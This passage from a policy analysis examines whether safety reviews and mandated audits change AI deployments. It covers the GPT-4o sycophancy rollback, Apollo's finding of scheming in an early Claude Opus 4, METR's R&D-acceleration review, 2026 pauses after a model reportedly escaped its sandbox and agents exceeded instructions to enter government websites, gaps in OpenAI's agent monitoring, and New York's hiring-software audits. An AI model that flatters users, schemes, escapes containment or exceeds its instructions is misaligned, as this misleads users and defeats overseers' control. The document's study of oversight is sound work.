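Agencies accept safeguards almost as readily, but it is often less clear what they have agreed to. A county that agrees to keep a child's risk score from investigators has accepted a definite rule, and a caseworker could report it for breaking that rule. But when an agency promises that each deployment will be "proportionate", the officers who want to deploy judge whether it is. Reviewers who want their conditions to last would do better to propose definite rules, even if these sound less ambitious.

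Reviewers' objections succeeded when they were supported by measurements or a politician. Poor results ended Smart Check and the West Midlands violence tool, and a bias study halted the cameras in Essex. In New Zealand a minister stopped the study, although the ethics review she had inherited was favourable. By contrast, the Met cited a court ruling in response to Fussey and Murray's legal objections, and Amsterdam overrode the objections of its claimants' representatives. In these cases, no adviser's objection in principle led an agency to give up a system that met its own targets.

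Agencies have a reason besides stubbornness to act on a failed test more readily than on an objection in principle. A failed test shows that a project won't achieve what the agency wanted, so officials can drop it without changing their minds about anything else. To accept an objection in principle, they must agree that their aim doesn't justify the harm to someone else. Officials may feel that elected politicians should make that choice, and Wiles held much the same view about face recognition. An adviser with such an objection may therefore be more likely to persuade a minister or a city council than the agency that asked for advice.

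Agencies could make better use of measurements by deciding in advance which results would end a project. A police force might announce before a trial that it will withdraw the cameras if more than one alert in ten is false, or if the software recognizes one ethnic group much more often than another. Reviewers could then debate these limits while officials were still undecided, and the force would find it harder to switch afterwards to a denominator that makes the error rate look lower.

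## Do AI companies' safety reviews delay or change what they release?

Frontier AI companies publish rules in advance about which test results oblige them to add safeguards or hold back a model. But they write the rules themselves, and their executives decide whether a model has met them. Since 2025 these companies have withdrawn an update to a chatbot, delayed a flagship model and paused training several times. Reviewers influenced some of these decisions, but more of them resulted from incidents and users' complaints.

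### From test results to a decision

OpenAI gave an unusually full description of its release process in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At that time a new version of the model behind ChatGPT went through four kinds of check:

1. Automated tests scored it on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
2. Experienced staff spent hours talking to it, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
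3. Safety tests looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with it, and a bad result could block the launch. For the most powerful models, staff and outside testers also looked for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
4. A small number of users tried it, and the company compared their ratings with those for the old version.

OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination (confidently stating something false). It mostly used the results to track progress, and they rarely blocked a launch directly.

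OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets separate rules for the most severe risks. Under the framework, the company does not release a model with a "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act.

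The advisory group is well informed but has little independence. Its members all work for the company and, unlike a medical review board, they cannot block a release by refusing approval. The word "sufficiently" is also open to interpretation, and the people who want to launch the model help decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company overriding its own testers. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings probably rewarded flattery, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly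 users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The testers who had doubts about the model were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly named as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from automated tests and user trials, and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

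The review therefore did not cause the withdrawal. OpenAI withdrew the update because of how the model behaved once the public was using it.

OpenAI's decision to launch the update was more defensible than it looks in hindsight, because vague doubts are often wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 good ones. If the company blocked all 35 updates that worried testers, it would stop 8 faulty ones (23%) and hold back 27 good ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones. But even at 23%, it would make sense to spend a few days finding out what was bothering the testers, which is a less drastic step than cancelling the update. OpenAI described its choice as one between launching and withholding the update, though it had time to investigate.

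Afterwards OpenAI changed its launch rules. It promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch
- block launches on the strength of testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- let volunteers try some models in an extra "alpha" phase before release
- announce even small updates, and list their known limitations

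The second promise matters most because it gives a tester's unease some formal weight, but it is also the hardest to check. Anyone can see whether OpenAI publishes release notes, but if it blocked a launch because testers had a bad feeling, the public would know only if the company disclosed it.

### Two outside reviews of Claude Opus 4

Outside testers can be blunter than staff. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long account of how the company tested the model. The card included results from two outside groups.

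Apollo Research tested an early version for deceptive behaviour and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic replied that its own tests of similar versions had largely agreed with Apollo's, and that it had since mitigated the problem. In Anthropic's tests, the released model behaved much better. The product did change after a reviewer objected, but it isn't clear that the objection was necessary, because Anthropic's staff had found much the same problem and would presumably have tried to fix it anyway.

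The second group was Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic asked it to assess the model's welfare. This was an unusual commission for the field because the reviewers were meant to protect the model, Anthropic's own product.

Eleos mainly interviewed Claude about whether it was conscious, what it preferred and how it felt about being released. Claude usually hedged, and its answers changed with how the interviewer framed the question. Eleos warned against taking these answers at face value. A language model learns from a great deal of human writing about feelings, so it can produce a moving account of its inner life whether or not it has one.

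No public evidence suggests that Eleos's assessment delayed or changed Claude Opus 4. Three months later, Anthropic gave the model the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly for the model's own sake, but it attributed the feature to its own pre-release tests, in which Claude had shown a consistent aversion to harmful tasks. Eleos may have helped the company take the subject seriously, but its assessment could hardly have blocked the launch, because there is no agreed measure of a model's welfare on which to base such a decision.

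### METR at Anthropic

In 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR carried out a much longer outside review, which studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If so, each model helps build the next one faster, leaving less time for safety work.

METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They saw data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model. This is far more than evaluators usually get before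 a launch, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one scale:

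| Estimate of the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

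Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model improves because the company trains it with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes half of the usual progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments does not speed up, researchers must work 3², or nine, times as fast to achieve this. Cotra puts the required speedup at about four to nine times, before she allows for good ideas getting harder to find.

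### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of how quickly methods were improving and details of what might slow progress.

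Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good, because explaining how to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of a report on the dangers of doing so. It is also convenient, because the same information is commercially valuable. METR had won the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is an improvement on METR's earlier risk report, from which a company could withdraw without readers knowing.

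Anthropic also narrowed the review midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so the company was not hiding a known bad result. But the check would have tested a claim that many AI companies make about themselves, and the public knows it was planned only because METR reported it.

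Outsiders can't see the best evidence for METR's conclusion, but there is some reason to believe it was strong. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and reviewers who change their minds have usually seen persuasive evidence. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

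Any pressure from Anthropic could have been to play the finding down or to play it up. The finding was an embarrassing safety warning, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and some investors would have been pleased that its research was going twice as fast.

### Did the review make Anthropic admit it had met its threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven progress. According to Cotra's summary, it is met when the company sees or expects its models improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic's public position moved towards that threshold over about three months.

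| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | AI makes research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic, in the private version | The best estimate is just under 2 and probably too high, but the true figure could exceed 2 |
| Early November | Anthropic, in a share filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | The speed-up is about 2 |
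| 10 November | Anthropic, in an amended filing | It has met the threshold |

The August entries come from Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. He also reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was literally true, but nobody can measure research progress to within 2%, and a reader would have thought Anthropic was safely below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

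Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-driven progress. It is unclear whether the review forced this admission. In its filing earlier that week, before METR's findings were public, Anthropic had already told investors that it was close to the threshold. But that filing could itself reflect METR's findings, since Anthropic had dealt with METR's staff for eleven weeks and must have read the report before publication in order to redact it. Anthropic and METR were also looking at the same internal data and might have reached the same view separately. Anthropic had a legal reason to choose its words carefully too, because a company selling shares can be sued for misleading investors.

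The review probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying "not yet". The timing can't show more than that.

Anthropic based its announcement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. The public figures don't settle this, because the estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the threshold and its confidence interval extends well to both sides. Under the policy, either observation or expectation is enough to meet the threshold. The distinction still matters for the August report, because if Anthropic met the threshold in November only by expecting more from future models, the August report was not necessarily wrong.

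METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic had their clearest effect on documents too. In the first, METR (2025) asked for more evidence about a report on sabotage risks, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. The next May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey whose sample and questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk. None of these public reviews identifies a model that Anthropic held back because of METR, though better documents are still worth having, especially if executives rely on them to decide what to release.

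### The delays and pauses of 2026

The companies did slow themselves down several times in 2026, for reasons that differ from case to case.

| Date | What the company did | Main cause on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | An incident, and the company's own early tests |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October | An incident |
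| 28 September | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own researchers' concerns |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models | Its chief executive's decision |

In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is apparently the event that Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes as an unreleased model escaping its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it. The second was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. Under the company's own rules, this result from its internal tests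 required stronger safeguards, but it is doubtful that OpenAI would also have paused training without the Hugging Face incident.

The September pause followed another incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of reviewers holding back a release. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports for the Associated Press that OpenAI delayed the model because its researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which increased the worry about unauthorized behaviour, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat this kind of problem as a reason to block a launch.

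The 2025 rules were probably not the only reason for the delay. OpenAI had paused training the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. It announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A researcher with the same doubts might have had less success in a quieter month. By mid-November OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the objection did not keep the Astra line off the market for long.

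### Reviewing models before they are finished

These incidents happened while the models were still in testing or training, so even a perfect review just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

OpenAI has responded by moving some of its checks earlier. On the day it announced the Astra delay, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make one as rigorous for AI.

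OpenAI had gone further by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures are more concrete than a promise to be careful, and an auditor could time the shutdown. The safety case, which is the argument for continuing training, is a weaker check because OpenAI wants to continue, writes the argument itself and decides whether it is good enough.

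### Six weeks or three days?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

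METR's report, published less than four weeks earlier, may have influenced this decision. But Brinsa notes that Amodei had already warned in September about AI building its successors and had called on the industry to slow down. The pause is therefore better evidence of Amodei's own beliefs than of any reviewer's influence. He could also end it without an outside reviewer's agreement.

The delay may also achieve less than it seems to. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that putting off the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Cotra divides progress into computing power and better methods, which may explain why the figure is so small. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so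 researchers can keep improving their methods and apply them when the big run starts.

That estimate measures how much the delay postpones dangerous capabilities, which was not Anthropic's main aim. If engineers use the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness, the delay could be well worth it even though dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. If the weeks pass without much improvement, the delay will have achieved very little by either standard. To judge it, outsiders would need to know what the company fixed as well as how long it paused.

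### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

The table of pauses lists no outside reviewer as a main cause. Outsiders have had more success getting companies to improve their safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. They reported in October 2026 that the system had gaps. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it has patched the gaps affecting its live systems, although METR has not verified this. OpenAI now also monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models. Here, at least, the change matches the criticism, although OpenAI may have planned some of it before METR arrived.

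Work like this depends on employees who can explain how the company works inside. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

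The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share information that company policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce a real policy more eagerly against people who annoy it. Publishing the investigation's findings and the exact policies would settle much of the dispute. OpenAI may have legitimate privacy reasons not to publish them, but until it does, outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right.

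METR published its criticism of OpenAI's monitoring 13 days after the dismissals, so they did not stop the outside review. Any damage will be harder to see. METR relied on about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, and an evaluator learns much less from such interviews if employees are worried about their jobs. Someone who is unsure whether an answer is allowed will probably leave it out, and the evaluator may never find out there was anything to ask about. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with the evaluator, before the work starts, on what staff may discuss, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

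## What changes when the law requires the organization to be reviewed?

METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access. When the law requires a review, an organization can't decline it, but lawmakers have mostly let the organization choose and pay its own reviewer. New York City has the longest record with this arrangement, under a law on hiring software that it began enforcing in July 2023.

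### New York's hiring audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores or sorts people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses one must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and race every year
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool, at least ten business days beforehand

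The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains the rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Auditors do not count as independent if they work for the employer or the software's vendor, have a financial interest in either company, or helped develop, sell or use the tool. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. The city does not approve auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own product.

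Under Local Law 144, an employer that skips the audit risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. If the result is bad, the law requires the employer only to publish it, although other laws ban discrimination.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 90 of the women. The rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90. That is above 0.8, the warning level under the four-fifths rule that HireVue's auditors used. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio.

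The ratio leaves out applicants who don't state their sex or race. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 83% of them lacked this information for some applicants. If *s* of *n* known women advanced and *x* applicants didn't state their sex, the women's true rate could be anywhere from *s* / (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). With 100 such applicants in the example above, that is 30% to 63%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.27.

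These limits assume that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

The ratio can also differ from the one at the employer's actual cut-off. For software that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, it interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

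Auditors don't have to check for bias by age or disability, or whether high scorers do the job well. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. They also don't report how biased the human recruiters are, so an applicant can't tell whether avoiding the software would help.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

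For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search employers' websites for audits and notices in autumn 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour per employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

Nobody outside these employers can know whether most of them were breaking the law. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could therefore buy the same product, and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Wright and colleagues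 call the result "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such software. It might have sent its notices by email, or posted the audit on a page the students missed. It might also never have heard of the law, or have commissioned an audit and hidden it. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

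Some employers are probably hiding bad results. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Withholding them can be rational because a published ratio below 0.8 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence, and a discrimination case can cost more than the city's fines.

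Selective publication can make hiring software look much fairer than it is. Suppose that 50 of 100 tools have a ratio below 0.8, and that employers publish audits for only 2 of those 50 tools but for 20 of the other 50. Only 9% of the published audits would then show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 50% of all the tools. The real evidence also suggests a gap. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, while auditors told Groves's team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short.

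Gerchick and colleagues report at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, a figure that looks very different. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and if each had an independent 2.3% chance of being low (nine in 386), about 38% of audits with 20 ratios would include at least one low ratio. Depending on which count they used, journalists could accurately describe the same software as nearly always fair or as often suspect.

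### What the auditors tested

Some of the published audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets employers pool their data, so a company can rely on an audit that includes hardly any of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers' audits of HireVue tools had identical results. When there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

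One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when information on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues could not find a published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. Clients with bad results may not have published them, so this doesn't prove that clients were buying good results. But nobody routinely re-checks the auditors' work, and Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. An employer can therefore choose an auditor who asks for less access or evidence.

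One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York, which is the clearest sign that the law affected anyone's use of these tools. This counts as "stopped" on the scale of uptake, though the employer stopped because of the duty to get an audit, not because of anything an auditor found. The researchers think the law's main benefit may be that it makes employers ask what their software does. That is plausible, but there is no well-documented case of an employer or vendor redesigning a tool because of one of these audits.

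### How the city enforced the law

The city waited for complaints and received very few. The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), his staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

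The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about whether auditors were independent. The department had seldom used its own procedures for these checks or asked the city's technology office for help.

The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and monitor the yearly deadline. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding breaches that no one has complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources.

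These refusals undermine much of what it accepted. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software scored her and can't know how much weight the employer gave the score, so she has little basis for a complaint, and a better telephone line won't change that. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become more consistent, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from that.

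The department has since become more ambitious. Early in 2026 it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). In the autumn he set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City Council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees in Local Law 25 of 2026. It isn't yet clear how much of this effort will go into hiring audits.

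Connecticut has copied parts of New York's law but not the audit. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that from October 2027 employers there must tell people which tool they use, its purpose and the data it analyses. Employers don't have to test the tool, but courts may take any testing for bias into account when someone sues. This could encourage more honest testing than New York's rule does, because an employer that looks for bias and fixes it may be better off in court.

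### Canada's questionnaire

Since 2020, a Canadian Treasury Board directive has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. Department staff answer questions about the system's risks, and the answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum. The score places the system at one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

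Staff also answer questions about safeguards. If they earn at least 80% of the available points for these, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A system that scores 55% would be at level III, where a human must make the final decision. The reduction lowers its score to about 47%, which is level II, where the software may decide alone. A department can therefore avoid the most important safeguard, a final decision by a human, by promising others.

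From level II upwards, the department must also get a peer review. It chooses whether to ask a government expert, an academic, a non-profit researcher or a contractor, or to publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Since 2023 it has had to publish at least a summary of the review before launch. This goes further than New York's law because outsiders can read the reviewer's criticisms while the department can still act on them.

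Few assessments have appeared. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues published a register of about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government, when the official portal held roughly 20 assessments. The uses without a published assessment were not necessarily breaches, since the directive excludes older systems, experiments and national security, and many AI tools don't help decide anyone's case. This is another example of null compliance, this time where the government assesses its own systems. The government published its own register of more than 400 AI systems in late 2025, which should make it easier to ask departments why a particular system has no assessment.

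There is no well-documented public case of an assessment or peer review stopping a Canadian system. Some assessments came too late to do so. For example, the immigration department began using a model to sort visitor visa applications in 2018, before the directive applied, and published an assessment in 2022. Staff may well have improved other systems while filling in the questionnaire, but a published form shows only the final answers, so earlier drafts would be better evidence of such changes.

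### Illinois and the White House

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI companies. Its law, SB 315, applies to "large frontier developers". According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each must "retain an independent third party" to perform a yearly audit from January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer therefore chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, as employers do in New York.

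In other respects the Illinois law is much stronger than New York's. It requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and it sets rules on conflicts of interest and publication (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. So far, evaluators have had to negotiate such access with each company.

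Developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether they have followed it, which is a narrower task than the word "audit" suggests. The auditor's report describes the developer's compliance and makes recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026). The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the law dictates which topics a framework covers, including cybersecurity and the risks from models that only staff use. But the company writes most of the promises. A company that promises to test every model for 30 days can fail its audit by stopping after 20, while a company that promises "appropriate" testing could pass after five.

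An audit like this is still worth having because companies sometimes break their own rules and outsiders seldom find out. But it could also lead lawyers to advise companies to make their frameworks vaguer before 2028.

The federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

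The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed with a White House task force to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company hires its own auditor and faces no penalty for missing the deadline. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to check.

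| | New York City | Canada | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Employers using hiring software | Federal departments | Large frontier developers | Six companies that signed |
| Who chooses and pays the reviewer | The employer or the vendor | The department | The developer | The company |
| What the reviewer checks | Selection rates by sex and race | The system and its risks | Whether the developer follows its framework | The safety of the company's models |
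| Penalty for having no review | $500 to $1,500 a day per violation | No fine | Action by the state attorney general | None |

### Taking the choice away from the company

None of the four arrangements assigns the reviewer or pays it from a common fund, although the Gujarat experiment suggests that doing both, and re-checking the results, can remove most false reports. New York would be a good place to try this. The city could keep a list of qualified firms, assign one to each employer at random and charge a standard fee. An impact ratio is simple arithmetic, so a second firm could recalculate a sample from the same records. Many of an auditor's decisions about a frontier company are judgements that would be harder to re-check, but assignment would at least stop the company from replacing an auditor who criticized it.

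In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho argue for going further and supporting auditors who have no contract with the company. They want a national incident reporting system, so that auditors know where to look, and an oversight board to set standards and accredit auditors. The United States created a similar board for accounting firms after Enron collapsed. In 2023 its inspectors found serious faults in nearly half of the company audits they examined. They choose many audits because they are risky, so the general rate is probably lower. New York has no comparable inspections of its bias auditors.

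### Access and publication

Guaranteed access works only if it covers whoever holds the records. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but most employers rent their software from vendors, who hold the training data and the code. Illinois avoids this problem because the developer is the company under audit.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is supposed to establish. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of "AI Assurance Levels", from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would catch a company trying to deceive its auditor. The scale would help readers compare audits, since a three-week audit and a year-long one can both end with "no serious problems found". A law could also require a higher level as models become more dangerous.

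The best evidence for a right to publish comes from an audit that no company commissioned. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed that face analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misjudged the sex of 31% and 23% of these women, respectively.

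The comparison isn't a randomized experiment, and the three companies might have improved anyway. But the size and timing of the change make it one of the strongest cases of an audit altering AI products. The auditors could test these services because anyone could send photographs to them. Outsiders can't test an employer's hiring software this way, or a model that a company uses only internally, so a right to publish is of little use for these systems without a right of access.

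New York's experience also shows that the audited organization shouldn't publish the audit itself. Wright and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues both recommend a central collection of audits. If the auditor had to send each result straight to the city, an employer could not hide a bad one or replace last year's figures with this year's. Gerchick and colleagues found employers and auditors replacing old figures with new ones at the same web address.

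### A duty to answer

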